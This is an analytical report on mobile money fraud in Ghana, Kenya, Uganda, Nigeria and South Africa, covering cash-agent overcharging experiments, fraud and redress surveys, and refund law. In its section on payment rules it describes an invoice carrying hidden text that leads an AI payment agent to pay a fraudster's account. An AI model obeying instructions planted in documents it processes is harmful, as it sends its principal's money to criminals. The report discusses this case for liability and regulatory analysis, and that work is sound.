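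It is less clear whether cash agents gained. Annan calculates that their daily profit on mobile money hardly changed, from 13.60 to 13.75 cedis, because extra sales made up for what they lost by cheating less. But he assumes that they keep the entire official fee. If they keep 40% of it, as in his later study, the same sales figures imply that their profit fell from about 8.80 to 6.25 cedis a day. Their sales of groceries and other goods also rose by about 55%, which may well have covered the difference. Still, cash agents on a low commission have a reason to start overcharging again once the fieldworkers have gone, and the study was too short to show whether they did.

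The phone company would probably have gained from running such a programme itself, since it earns a share of every official fee. J-PAL's *Decreasing Mobile Money Vendor Misconduct through Information Sharing in Ghana*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, puts the cost at about $4 per person. When Annan asked 29 of the company's managers to predict the results, most expected no effect.

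### Adding competitors

A customer who knows the right price still needs another agent to go to. For his entry experiment, Annan worked with the bank GCB and with MTN, which has about 90% of the mobile money market run by phone companies in Ghana. MTN had stopped accepting new cash agents at the time, but Annan persuaded the companies to make an exception, according to a later version of the paper (Annan 2025).

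The experiment covered 136 localities, each with about 5,000 people and four or five cash agents. The companies signed up one more agent per locality in a third of them, three more in another third, and none in the rest. Annan chose the new agents at random from about five suitable shops in each place, which already sold things like rice or building materials. Getting them permits, SIM cards and training took around six months, and 170 of a planned 181 opened.

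Existing cash agents who faced new competition overcharged 35% less often than those in villages without newcomers. The newcomers overcharged 28% less often than the existing cash agents beside them. The summary figure, that misconduct fell by half, combines these two differences, since newcomers overcharged roughly half as often as cash agents in villages without newcomers. If overcharging in those comparison villages stayed near its starting level of just over 30%, a customer in a village with a newcomer would have been overcharged about 20% of the time at her usual cash agent and about 15% at the new one.

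The 35% figure is the better evidence about competition, because those cash agents were the same kind of people as before. The newcomers differed in other ways: they had just been trained, staff had put up stickers or price lists in their shops, and they had another business to lose if customers felt cheated. Annan favours this last explanation in an interview that VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025) summarises.

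Customers' trust did not improve, in surveys or in a game where they chose how much real money to send to an anonymous local cash agent. People may need more than seven months to notice they are being cheated less, particularly if they never knew how often it happened. Customers in the 2019 villages had guessed that cash agents overcharged far more often than they did.

### Men and women as cash agents and customers

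Annan used a matching experiment to study which cash agents cheat which customers. Customers normally choose their cash agent, so a difference between male and female cash agents might only reflect the customers they attract. Annan avoided this problem by randomly assigning trained customers to cash agents. A pilot in 2019 used four trained customers and 942 transactions. In the main phase in 2021, 20 men and 20 women made 1,165 transactions with 163 cash agents.

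Female cash agents were 10 percentage points more likely to overcharge than male agents, a relative difference of 37%. Female customers were also overcharged more often than male customers. Overcharging was 13 points more likely when a woman served a man than when both were men, 15 points more likely when a man served a woman, and 20 points more likely when both were women.

The evidence that gender matters is stronger for customers than for cash agents. The male and female test customers had similar backgrounds, used the same script and made the same transactions, so the gap between them is hard to explain except by how cash agents treated them. In follow-up surveys, cash agents said they thought women knew less about finance. Cash agents, however, did not enter the business at random, and the women had lower household incomes than the men. Annan thinks the women depended more on the extra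 money. If so, replacing them with equally poor men would achieve little, but a higher commission might help.

### Why the published rates differ

Annan told VoxDev that cash agents overcharge on "one in four, one in five" transactions, but the baseline rate in his entry experiment was over 30%. Other sources give rates from 8% to 42% for Uganda and Nigeria. These figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

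The Ghanaian figures all come from test transactions. The 22% and the matching pilot's 23% are from the same 130 localities in the same year, and probably overlap heavily. The main matching phase found 27% in a different district in 2021. The figure of over 30% is from other villages in 2023, where the test customers also bought SIM cards and airtime. Annan lists SIM purchases among the transactions most prone to overcharging, so the different mix of transactions could alone explain several percentage points of the increase. The figures therefore don't show that overcharging rose by half between 2019 and 2023.

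J-PAL cites misconduct rates of 32% in Uganda and 42% in Nigeria, which come from consumer surveys, not audits. It took them from a 2021 presentation by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, and Annan's own paper describes nearly identical numbers as the share of consumers who reported overcharging. The final report on the Ugandan survey, Bird and Mazer's *Uganda Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey* (2021), puts the share at 31% of 762 people interviewed by phone. For Nigeria, Blackmon and colleagues give 33% of 741. The 42% figure probably came from an early part of the sample. In December 2020, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *IPA Consumer Protection Quarterly* (2020), the only Nigerian interviews ready were from Kaduna State, and those from Lagos and Enugu came later.

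The share of users affected by misconduct is usually much higher than the share of transactions affected. If cash agents overcharge on one transaction in 20, at random, a customer who makes eight transactions has about a one in three chance of being overcharged at least once. The Ugandan and Nigerian surveys covered the whole period since January 2020, so their 31% and 33% could reflect a fairly low rate per transaction, or a higher rate that customers often failed to notice.

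*Measuring the True Cost of Digital Financial Services in Uganda* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2025) reports an audit of 409 cash agents in 49 locations in 2022. Researchers sent professional and local test customers to the agents and surveyed real customers as they left. They found overcharging on 19% of transactions, compared with 7% in Tanzania and 5% in Bangladesh. The published rate averages the professional visits with the customer survey, so it isn't a pure audit figure, but it is the closest Ugandan equivalent to Annan's.

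| Rate | Place and year | What it counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22–23% | Ghana, 2019 | Test transactions |
| 27% | Ghana, 2021 | Test transactions |
| Over 30% | Ghana, 2023 | Test transactions, including SIM cards and airtime |
| 19% | Uganda, 2022 | Test transactions averaged with customers' reports |
| 31% | Uganda, 2020 | Users who recalled any overcharge since January |
| 33% | Three Nigerian cities, 2020–21 | Users who recalled any overcharge since January 2020 |
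| 8% | Uganda, 2025 | Users who recalled an extra fee in their last transaction |

The last row is from Innovations for Poverty Action's *Uganda 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026). It is a rate per transaction, but it relies on customers recognising an extra fee, so the drop from 19% may be partly or wholly due to a change of method. Nigeria has no comparable audit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Understanding Consumer Protection Risks Faced by Nigerian Digital Finance Users* reports that nearly two in five cash agents charge more than the central bank's maximum, but this is a share of cash agents, so it can't be compared with the other figures either. More recently, *Consumer Protection in Digital Financial Services* (Mwesigwa, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2024) still lists overcharging among the main complaints across 24 Nigerian states.

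In Kenya, only 3% of users reported it in the same round of surveys, probably because M-Pesa customers mostly use their own accounts, where Safaricom's system deducts the fee automatically.

When cash agents in the 2021 phase overcharged, they took a small sum, 2.19 cedis on average, but this was about 54% of the average official charge. Annan extrapolates from this kind of figure to a national cost of 155 million cedis a month. That estimate is almost certainly too high because it applies the rural overcharging rate to the value of all mobile money transactions in Ghana, including transfers customers make on their own phones without a cash agent.

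### Employees

A cash agent who overcharges takes a few cedis from each of many customers, but an employee who can replace SIM cards or reset PINs can help criminals empty a customer's whole account. An employee who can look up balances can also help them choose customers with enough money to target.

The main public measure of insider fraud in Kenya is the number of people Safaricom dismisses in fraud cases, which rose from 24 in the year to March 2022 to 118 in the year to March 2026. As with its SIM-swap investigations, the rise may partly reflect better detection. A fall would also be ambiguous, because a company that stopped looking for fraud would dismiss fewer people too.

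The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, also treats insider fraud as one of the main types of mobile money fraud. This confirms that operators worry about their own staff, but it doesn't measure how much those staff steal.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on employees comparable to Annan's. A phone company could run one without much difficulty by requiring a second employee to approve SIM replacements in randomly chosen shops, sending test customers to shops with and without the requirement, and comparing how many improper requests succeed. Until someone does this, claims that a particular control has reduced insider fraud rest on before-and-after comparisons, which would have been wrong by a third in Annan's villages.

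### Companies with a connection to the system

Banks, utilities and shops often connect to mobile money through an aggregator, a company that maintains the technical links to several phone companies for its clients. An aggregator sends payment instructions in bulk, and the phone company generally trusts them because they arrive over an approved connection.

In October 2020 intruders exploited this trust in Uganda by breaking into the aggregator Pegasus Technologies. They used its connection to send money to mobile money accounts, then withdrew it as cash. Press reports at the time put the loss at around $3.2 million and said about 2,000 SIM cards were involved. Stanbic Bank and the phone companies MTN and Airtel suspended transfers between bank accounts and mobile money, and said customers' balances were unaffected. If that is right, the companies bore the loss.

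The press figures are rough, and one incident isn't enough to estimate how often aggregators are breached. But it shows that a thief with access to an aggregator's connection can steal money without a customer's PIN or a SIM swap. This matters for AI agents because many will presumably send payments through outside companies, and a phone company can't closely inspect each one's security.

Outsiders can inspect the apps that customers install. In 2015 Bradley Reaves and colleagues at the University of Florida published a security audit of mobile money apps for Android phones. They first ran automated tools on all 46 apps they could find, but concluded that the results were unreliable. They then analysed seven apps manually, following what each did when a customer registered, logged in and made a payment.

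Most of the seven apps had serious flaws. Some didn't properly check that they were connected to the provider's real server, so an attacker who controlled the Wi-Fi network could pose as it. Others used encryption their developers had invented, which is usually much easier to break than a standard method. Depending on the app, an attacker could impersonate the customer, change a payment in transit or read her financial records.

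The researchers told the providers what they had found and repeated the exercise on a larger scale a year later. Security had improved only marginally. This is evidence about time to stop, since the providers had not fixed most of the problems within a year, even after a specific warning from outside experts.

However, the audit is old, and the seven apps served customers in India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand, so it doesn't show how safe My OneApp is today. The researchers also didn't look for thefts. Many customers in Africa at the time used text menus on basic phones, and those menus have different weaknesses from apps.

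The researchers also found that the providers' terms of service generally made the customer responsible for any payment made with her credentials, even if a flaw in the provider's own app had exposed them.

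## User surveys on who loses money and who gets it back

User surveys can find some of the victims who are missing from police files and company fraud counts. In Kenya, 14% of the users interviewed in 2025 had lost money to fraud in the previous year. Among those who had lost money to fraud, unexpected fees or service failures, fewer than half asked anyone to fix the problem.

The share of users whom fraudsters target is easily confused with the share who lose money. CGAP's *Findex 2025*, an article from a financial inclusion research group at the World Bank, describes 43% of digital finance users in Senegal as victims of scams but reports that 8% lost money to fraud. Presumably, most of the 43% had received a suspicious message and ignored it.

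### From a scam call to a refund

*Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) covered all four steps: being targeted, losing money, complaining and getting money back. Interviewers stopped 1,000 users in markets, half in Nairobi and Mombasa and half in two rural counties. The main questions covered the past 12 months. The survey defined a fraud attempt as someone contacting the respondent and trying to trick them into sharing financial information or authorising a transaction. *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025) used the same design with 1,001 people. Neither sample is nationally representative. City-dwellers make up half of each sample, but only 25% of users in Kenya and 19% in Uganda.

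Innovations for Poverty Action's *Tanzania 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2026) belongs to the same series. The figures on attempts and losses in Nigeria come from Mwesigwa and colleagues. *Gender & Consumer Protection Learning Agenda* (Perlik, Blackmon and Adams, 2025) collects results from CGAP's surveys in West Africa and adds the Nigerian complaint rate.

| Country | Reported a fraud attempt | Lost money to fraud | Sought redress | Recovered some or all |
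| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya, 2025 | 70% | 14% | 43% | 41% |
| Uganda, 2025 | 61% | 9% | 27% | 20% |
| Tanzania, 2025 | 86% | 6% | 35% | – |
| Nigeria, 2024 | 58% (ever) | 6% (any problem, not only fraud) | 54% | – |
| Senegal | 43% | 8% | 47% | – |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 28% | 5% | 33% | – |
| Burkina Faso | 18% | 3% | – | – |

The first two columns are shares of all users. In the top three rows, "sought redress" is a share of people who lost money to fraud, fees or service failures; in the other rows, it is a share of people who had any problem, whether or not they lost money. The last column is a share of those who sought redress over lost money, and a dash means no comparable figure. The series does not include South Africa or Ghana. MyJoyOnline reports that the World Bank's Findex survey lists Ghana among a few countries where phone owners both receive many scams and often send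 money in response.

The number of attempts is a poor guide to the number of losses. Tanzanians reported the most attempts, but only about one loss for every 14 people targeted, compared with one for every seven in Uganda and one for every five in Kenya. Tanzanians may be more careful, or Kenyan fraudsters more skilful, or respondents may differ in what they count as an attempt.

Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough estimate of how many people who lose money get any of it back by complaining, about 18% in Kenya and 5% in Uganda. These figures count someone who recovered a tenth of her loss the same as someone who recovered it all, so they don't measure the share of lost money recovered. The samples are also small. About a third of the Kenyans had sought redress and half of those cases involved lost money, so the 41% is based on roughly 165 respondents. The Ugandan 20% is based on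 about 95. The gap between the countries is too large to be chance, but it may partly reflect different complaints, since Kenyans most often sought redress for money sent to a wrong number and Ugandans for unexpected fees.

Fraud victims probably do worse than complainants overall. About half of the Kenyans who lost money to fraud sought redress, and most of those who did were dissatisfied with the outcome, whereas 68% of all Kenyan complainants were satisfied.

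Many victims may be right not to complain. The median Ugandan victim lost $22 in the most recent incident. With a 20% chance of success, a complaint is then worth about $4.40, even if success means full repayment. Nearly one in five Ugandan complainants had to spend money on airtime or travel, and those who did spent $4.32 on average. Complaints succeed more often in Kenya, but 36% of complainants there had to spend money, and a quarter of all users had struggled to reach customer care in the past year.

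### Where the Kenyan figures come from

Blackmon, Mazer and Warren (2021) interviewed 793 Kenyan users by phone in September and October 2020 for the *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey*, and 56% reported phishing by phone or text message at any time since January. Surveys in Uganda and Nigeria, which also covered the period since January, found that fraudsters had targeted 33% and 26% of users. Perlik and colleagues cite all three percentages but give the period as 90 days, which is almost certainly a mistake.

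A more alarming figure from the same Kenyan survey, that 38% of users lost money in 90 days, seems to have the same problem. Of those users, 91% had sent the money to a wrong number, which comes to about 34% of the whole sample. But only 35% of the sample reported doing this at any time since January. Unless almost everyone who made the mistake made it in the last three months, the 38% must cover the longer period too. (The 2025 report gives the same 35% yet another recall period, 12 months.)

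The rate of attempts in Kenya hardly changed in five years, going from 69% to 70%. The 2025 report puts the earlier figure at 69% rather than 56%, apparently using the same 793 interviews and a broader definition of an attempt. On the same basis, Uganda's rate rose from 49% to 61%.

The claim that 9.8% of Kenyan mobile money users lose money comes from the Central Bank of Kenya's *2024 FinAccess Household Survey* (2024), a national survey of more than 20,000 adults. FSD Kenya's *2024 FinAccess household survey infographic* (2024) describes these people as having "lost money from their accounts", which could happen in many ways. Kenyans.co.ke's *KNBS Report Outlines 7 Ways Kenyans Lost Money in 2024* gives the main causes as accidental transfers (70%), fraud by the provider's own staff (19%) and reversals (15%). The article describes the 70% as a share of Kenyans, but it has to be a share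 of those who lost money, which means the 9.8% mostly measures mistakes.

In the 2019 round of FinAccess, 8.4% of mobile money users had lost funds, and 70% of those cases were phone or text message fraud, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Kenya Consumer Protection in Digital Finance Survey Report*. Five years later, the reported share of losses caused by fraud had fallen from a majority to a minority, while the overall loss rate had barely changed. A change in the questions or answer options seems more likely than a real shift of that size.

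If 70% of the 9.8% were accidents, only about 3% of Kenyan users may have lost money to fraud in 2024, compared with the 14% that Blackmon and colleagues found in 2025. A late-2024 survey by the credit bureau TransUnion found 11%, according to allAfrica's *82pc of Kenyans Targeted By Fraud in Late 2024*. FinAccess has by far the best sample, but it covers all of household finance, and people remember more losses when an interviewer asks a series of questions about fraud, as Blackmon and colleagues' interviewers did. The true rate is probably between 3% and 14%.

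The claim that only 8% of Kenyan victims complain has no clear source. It doesn't match either of Innovations for Poverty Action's Kenyan surveys, in which 88% of people with a financial loss took some action in 2020 and about half of fraud victims sought redress in 2025. It might come from a narrower question about formal complaints. Perlik and colleagues cite a survey in Bangladesh, India and Kenya in which 12% of women and 18% of men had registered a formal complaint. The 8% figure is best left out of any estimate until someone finds its source.

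### Getting an M-Pesa transfer back

Safaricom's Hakikisha feature shows senders the recipient's registered name so that they can cancel a wrong transfer. In the 2025 survey, 89% of Kenyans said they had to complete an extra check before sending money to a new number. Even so, 80% of those who used payment services had at some point sent money to the wrong number.

A customer who notices the mistake forwards the confirmation text to 456, Safaricom's number for reversals, or contacts customer care. Safaricom then checks whether the money is still in the recipient's account. If it is, the company can put a hold on it, and normally asks the recipient to agree before returning it. If the recipient refuses, Safaricom can't settle the dispute from its ledger, because a payment to a wrong number looks the same there as a payment for goods by a sender who wants to keep them and get the money back.

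In practice the deadline is the recipient's next withdrawal, which may come within minutes or after several days. After that, Safaricom generally won't replace the money from its own funds. The sender can ask the recipient to repay her, or she can report him to the police. Either is more likely to work after a typing error, when the recipient is a stranger registered under his own name, than after a fraud, when he expected the money and may be using a SIM card in someone else's name.

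In Kenya and Uganda, one of the most common tricks fraudsters use is to persuade someone to reverse a payment, for example by claiming to have sent it by accident. Automatic reversals on request would help honest senders, but they would also let dishonest customers take back their payments after leaving the shop with the goods.

It is unclear how often Kenyans recover wrong transfers, because the two editions of the 2025 survey contradict each other. In the original edition of Innovations for Poverty Action's *Kenya 2025 Financial Consumer Protection Survey* (2025), 68% of people who had sent money to a wrong number could not get it back. The edition revised in July 2026 changes this to 32% on the page about wrong transfers but still has 68% in the summary. The two numbers add up to 100, so somebody probably swapped the people who recovered their money with those who didn't. The 32% is more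 likely to be right because it is the revised figure. It also fits the 2020 survey, where nearly all losses were wrong transfers and 64% of the people affected reached a resolution that satisfied them. In Uganda, 58% of people who had sent money to a wrong number couldn't recover it.

A customer who is unhappy with Safaricom's answer can complain to the central bank, which oversees payment companies, or sue in the small claims court, which hears cases worth up to a million shillings. Neither is designed for her problem. A 2018 draft law would have created a financial ombudsman, but it had not passed by about 2021, according to CGAP.

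### The ombud in South Africa

South Africa has the kind of institution that the Kenyan bill proposed. The National Financial Ombud Scheme began work in March 2024, when four older schemes merged, including the one for banks. A customer must complain to her bank first. If the bank rejects the complaint or doesn't answer, she can take it to the ombud for free and without a lawyer. The ombud gets the bank's records and its response, tries to arrange a settlement, and can issue a ruling that binds the bank.

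The Kenyan reversal is faster than the ombud, but it can only return money that is still in the recipient's account. The ombud is too slow to stop a thief from withdrawing the cash, but it can still order the bank to repay the customer from the bank's own money afterward. This only helps if the bank did something wrong, so a customer who approved the payment herself, or gave a caller her one-time code, will often lose her claim.

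The ombud also handles complaints only about the financial companies it covers. After a SIM swap, a South African customer can take a complaint about her bank to the ombud, but she has to take a complaint about the phone company that moved her number to the telecoms regulator or to court. No user survey follows South African victims from the loss to the refund, so there is no way to tell whether they recover their money more often than Kenyans do.

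### Who fares worse

One international survey seems to support the idea that fraud mostly hits poor and less educated users. For Consumers International's *Building Consumer Resilience in Digital Finance*, researchers surveyed over 3,000 urban consumers in eight countries, including Kenya and Nigeria. Among the more vulnerable, 52% reported falling victim to scams, compared with 19% of the less vulnerable, and 61% had difficulty seeking redress, compared with 38%.

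These gaps are large, but they are weak evidence about Kenya or Nigeria. The definition of vulnerability is broad. It covers health costs, caring duties, informal work and weak digital skills, and as many as 75% of consumers meet it to some degree. The eight countries also include Britain and the United States. If vulnerable respondents mostly live in countries with more fraud, the gaps could partly reflect differences between countries.

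Surveys within single countries show a different pattern. In Uganda, better educated and urban users were more likely to have lost money to fraud, and fraudsters targeted richer users more. In Kenya, urban and middle-aged users lost money more often, but poverty, education and financial literacy made no significant difference to the number of fraud attempts. Nigeria was an exception, with less advantaged users more exposed. Better-off people keep more money in their accounts and use them more, which makes them more attractive to criminals. They may also be more likely to recognise a fraud and mention it.

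The advantages of education are clearer after people have lost money. Ugandans who were better educated, more financially literate or older were significantly more likely to recover it. The same loss hurts a poor household more. The median Ugandan loss of $22 is 23% of typical monthly household income in the areas surveyed, and half of respondents would have struggled to raise $52 within 30 days in an emergency.

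Rural Kenyans recovered money more often than urban Kenyans. They also complained more about wrong transfers and less about fraud, which may explain the whole difference, since wrong transfers are easier to reverse.

Differences between men and women are mostly small. Perlik and colleagues found six sources in which women reported slightly fewer fraud attempts than men. Women may be slightly more likely to fall for a scam once it reaches them, but the evidence on losses is mixed. In Senegal, 28% of women who had a problem lost money, compared with 35% of men. In Côte d'Ivoire, 16% of women who encountered scams lost money, compared with 12% of men. Women seem to complain less. They made 35% of the complaints to Ugandan phone companies, although they were 45% of subscribers. Their complaints succeeded about as often as men's.

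The effect of phone type is largely unknown because Blackmon and colleagues don't break down losses that way. Smartphones expose their owners to fake finance apps, which had taken money from 6% of the Kenyans and 3% of the Ugandans in the past year. People with basic phones avoid this fraud, but they can't use the apps in which companies are putting their newest protections. The data are public, so anyone could easily compare losses among smartphone and basic-phone users, though the two groups also differ in age and income.

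Among survey respondents, 36% of Ugandans and 10% of Kenyans had a SIM card in somebody else's name. This is a less visible disadvantage, because they may struggle to prove that the account is theirs when they report a loss or ask the company to freeze it. In Uganda, having a SIM card in another person's name was more common among young and less educated users.

### What people forget, hide or misread

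People can easily forget small losses, particularly over 12 months, and can mistakenly place an older, memorable loss in the past year. Researchers can check some kinds of memory against observation. In the Ugandan survey, respondents' answers implied that 73% of cash agents displayed a price list, but test customers saw one only 58% of the time. Nobody seems to have checked reported fraud losses, which would require comparing respondents' answers with their transaction histories.

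Some victims probably hid their losses out of shame. Among Kenyans who told an interviewer they had lost money to fraud, 67% had felt embarrassed or ashamed, and in Uganda 70% had. The most ashamed victims may have told the interviewer that nothing had happened. Interviewers also spoke only to people who had used a service in the past year, so they missed anyone who had lost money earlier and given up on mobile money.

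Some apparent thefts are fees. A quarter of Ugandans had seen a deduction in the past year that they didn't understand at first, and about a third of them never learned the cause. Most of these fees came from the provider itself. Someone who never finds out may reasonably conclude that a thief or a dishonest employee took the money. Estimates of how many users lose money also depend heavily on what counts as a loss. *Responsible Digital Finance Ecosystem (RDFE)* (Duflos, Izaguirre and colleagues, 2024) reports that in CGAP's surveys, 32% to 40% of users in Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire lost money to some risk of digital finance, a category that includes unexpected costs and failed transactions. This is at least four times the share who lost money to fraud.

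National totals are even less reliable. Blackmon and colleagues estimate that fraud costs Kenyan users about $280 million a year, multiplying the average loss per respondent, $9.08, by 30.8 million users. Only 14% of respondents lost anything, so the average victim lost around $65 in the year. That is over three times the median loss in the latest incident, so a few large losses must make up much of the total. With 1,000 respondents, a single person who lost $1,000 adds about $31 million to the national estimate.

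## What regulators can require, see and stop

A company usually has to refund a fraud victim for a payment she did not authorise, but usually not if it followed her instructions. When an AI agent sent the payment, it may be hard to tell whether she authorised it.

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published by the British security think tank RUSI in December 2026, Arzu Abbasova gives the example of a very small business that lets an AI agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays him. The owner never clicked a malicious link or approved this particular payment.

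British law offers her two routes to a refund, and she could fail on both. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly repay a payment that the customer did not consent to. But customers can consent in advance, so the bank can argue that she consented when she told the agent to settle invoices. Since October 2024, a separate scheme has required banks to reimburse victims of authorised payment fraud, including very small businesses. It applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", so it may not cover her, because this fraudster manipulated only her software.

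The bank's argument that the owner consented is much weaker if she limited the agent's authority. If she allowed it to pay only existing suppliers, using bank details she had checked, a payment to a new account was outside her permission. If she told it to pay whatever invoices arrived, the bank has a decent case. The British regulations also put the burden of proof on the bank, and a record that someone used the right credentials isn't necessarily enough to meet it.

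On the second route, the owner could reply that deceiving her software is a way of deceiving her, just as a fraudster who fools a bookkeeper in effect fools the business. This seems reasonable, but she can't rely on this argument until a court or regulator accepts it.

### The same invoice in South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria

South Africa has had a law on software agents since 2002. The Electronic Communications and Transactions Act recognises contracts that an "electronic agent" makes, and presumes that they bind the person using it, whether or not that person reviewed what it did. If someone programs a system to send messages automatically, the act also treats those messages as that person's own, unless it is proved that the system did not execute its programming properly.

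That exception made sense for ordering systems that followed fixed rules, but it is unclear what "programming" means for a language model. The owner could argue that she set the agent up to pay her suppliers and it didn't. The bank could reply that the model did what such models do, which is follow the text in front of them. A court might also decide that these provisions only settle whose message it was, and use other principles to decide who bears a fraud loss.

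South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has decided a version of the invoice case with a human payer. In 2019 Judith Hawarden, who was buying a house, received emailed bank details that a hacker had altered, and paid him 5.5 million rand. In June 2024 the court held that the law firm handling the sale was not liable, largely because she could have checked the details herself. She didn't sue her bank, so the case doesn't settle what a bank would owe. But the same reasoning could count against people who use AI agents, since they do so largely to avoid checking each invoice themselves.

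Kenya's National Payment System Act of 2011, with the regulations of 2014, requires payment companies to safeguard customers' money and run a complaints system. It does not appear to create a general right to a refund after fraud, or to state as clearly as British law who must prove that a customer consented. Companies' own terms cover much of what the law leaves out, and M-Pesa's make the customer responsible for transactions made with her PIN. Responsibility for payments made under standing permission, without a PIN entered at the time, would depend heavily on how Safaricom worded the new terms. The June 2026 ruling against Safaricom and Diamond Trust Bank suggests that Kenyan courts will hold companies liable for carelessness, but the customer in that case had lost her number to a SIM swap and had not given anyone permission to pay.

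The difference between an authorised and an unauthorised payment matters even more in Nigeria. Under the Cybercrimes Act of 2015, a bank that debits an account without authorisation must show legal authority for the debit or reverse it within 72 hours of the customer's written notice. A customer who authorised the payment has no comparable right. After a security breach, the customer must also prove under the act that the bank could have done more to protect her information, which is difficult without seeing the bank's records.

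### Nigeria's draft refund rules

Nigeria has proposed a remedy for people whom fraudsters trick into approving a payment. The Central Bank of Nigeria's *Draft Guidelines for Handling Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2025) cover every institution the central bank licenses, including mobile money operators. They also cover payments that customers make through text menus on basic phones. Neither Kenya nor South Africa seems to have proposed an equivalent.

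Under the draft, a victim should report the fraud within 24 hours and normally loses her claim after 72 hours. Her bank must tell any other institution involved within 30 minutes of her complaint. The bank has 24 hours to acknowledge the report and give her a case number, and 14 working days to investigate. If it approves a refund, it must pay within another 48 hours, so she could wait about three weeks for her money. The central bank could also order the settlement system to hold back the full value of a fraudulent payment, even after the money had moved to a second or third institution.

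The 30-minute rule is probably the most useful part for stopping fraud, although a thief near a cash agent can still be faster. The 72-hour reporting limit could be a problem for people using AI agents, who may only learn of a payment when the real supplier asks for the money. The draft does allow late reports for good reasons, and lists when the customer became aware of the fraud as one of them.

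Read literally, the refund conditions contradict each other. A customer qualifies only if she had no cause to suspect fraud, reported it in time and was not negligent, and if her financial institution failed to use appropriate fraud controls. But another clause splits the cost equally between the sending and receiving institutions when the customer qualifies and neither institution is at fault. That clause could hardly ever apply if every refund requires a failure by the institution. The central bank presumably meant customers to get refunds even when neither institution is at fault, but an institution could cite the stricter wording to refuse a claim.

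It is also unclear whether the invoice case would qualify. The draft defines inducement as deceiving or otherwise persuading "an individual", which raises the same difficulty as in Britain. The owner never saw the invoice, so she had no cause to suspect fraud, but her bank could call it negligent to let software choose the payee. The test is what a competent person would do in similar circumstances, and her conduct can't yet be compared with any settled practice for using AI agents.

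The draft appears to cover sellers who take the money and disappear, a common fraud that has little to do with technology, because its introduction includes payees who wilfully refuse to fulfil an obligation. *When digital payments go wrong* (Anuforo, 2026) describes a Nigerian woman who lost 340,000 naira to this kind of fraud. When she complained to the payment platform, it advised her to get a court order, but she didn't know how.

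The central bank released the draft on 26 November 2025, according to Nairametrics' *CBN proposes 48 hour reimbursement window after APP fraud investigations* (2025). It is an exposure draft, published for comment, so customers can't rely on it unless a final version has followed. The draft would also put no duties on the phone company that moved a victim's number or on the developer of an AI agent, unless the central bank licenses them too.

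### Who supervises what

| Matter | Kenya | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment companies | Central Bank of Kenya | South African Reserve Bank |
| Fair treatment of financial customers | Central Bank of Kenya, with the Competition Authority | Financial Sector Conduct Authority |
| Phone companies | Communications Authority | Independent Communications Authority |
| Personal data | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Information Regulator |
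| Fraud as a crime | Directorate of Criminal Investigations | South African Police Service |
| Individual complaints about financial companies | The regulators above, or a court | National Financial Ombud Scheme |

A SIM-swap theft can involve nearly every row of this table. The telecoms regulator can examine how the number moved, the central bank can examine how the money left, and the police can look for the thief, but none of them is responsible for the whole loss. A Kenyan lawyer who argued for limits on AI agents at the April event in Nairobi makes a similar complaint about financial crime in *Kenya Trends and Developments* (Muraguri, Okaka and Kabue, 2026). The paper describes reporting and recourse as weak and calls for closer cooperation between the central bank, the Capital Markets Authority and the Financial Reporting Centre, which handles money-laundering reports. It doesn't mention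 the telecoms regulator, which seems at least as important for fraud by phone.

Some failures of AI agents may not clearly be the responsibility of any of these bodies. Suppose an AI agent starts misreading a common type of receipt and sends thousands of payments to the wrong Till numbers. The police have no thief to arrest, nobody has moved a SIM card or leaked personal data, and every payment looks properly approved. That leaves the central bank, which may not hear of the problem for some time. Its 2019 cybersecurity guideline requires payment companies to report serious cyber incidents within 24 hours, but a misread receipt does not clearly count as one.

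Prompt injection is a crime, so the police would have a role, but they can't order a developer to fix the software. The central bank can give orders to Safaricom, but its authority is less clear if the AI agent belongs to an independent developer who connects to M-Pesa. Kenya's payment act defines payment service providers broadly enough that it might cover such a developer, who in effect helps to send payments. The central bank would still have to interpret the act that way and then find the developer.

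Muraguri and colleagues describe a service called Ziidi Trader that now lets M-Pesa customers trade shares. An agent with access to the whole app could therefore pay a bill under one regulator's rules and buy shares under another's.

### Eight years of unlicensed digital lending

Kenya's digital lenders are probably the best precedent for how long a gap like this can last. From the mid-2010s, companies such as Tala and Branch used software to analyse data on a customer's phone and decide within minutes whether to lend. Because they took no deposits, they did not need a licence from the central bank, which supervised deposit-taking institutions.

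| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2014 | Tala starts lending in Kenya |
| November 2019 | The Data Protection Act takes effect, with limits on fully automated decisions |
| April 2020 | The central bank stops unregulated digital lenders from reporting borrowers to credit bureaus |
| December 2021 | A new law lets the central bank license digital lenders |
| March 2022 | The central bank issues detailed regulations |
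| September 2022 | It licenses the first ten, out of 288 applicants |
| June 2025 | 126 lenders have licences, out of more than 700 applicants |

Kenya created the power to license digital lenders about seven years after Tala launched, and used it about a year later. The failed 2018 ombudsman bill would also have covered these lenders.

In the meantime, lenders listed people as defaulters over tiny sums, and some phoned borrowers' friends and relatives to shame the borrowers into paying. MicroSave Consulting, a financial inclusion consultancy, reported in 2019 that credit bureaus had listed 2.7 million Kenyans as bad borrowers over three years, at least 400,000 of them for less than $2. Banks also reported borrowers to the bureaus, so unlicensed lenders were responsible for only some of the listings.

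Even before the new law, Kenya's central bank could act through the credit bureaus. In April 2020 it had no direct power over the lenders, but it licensed the bureaus and could tell them whose reports to accept. From early 2023, Google similarly required lending apps in its Kenyan store to show a licence or proof that they had applied for one. The central bank could take the same approach to AI agents by setting conditions on the use of Safaricom's interfaces, even if the developers are abroad.

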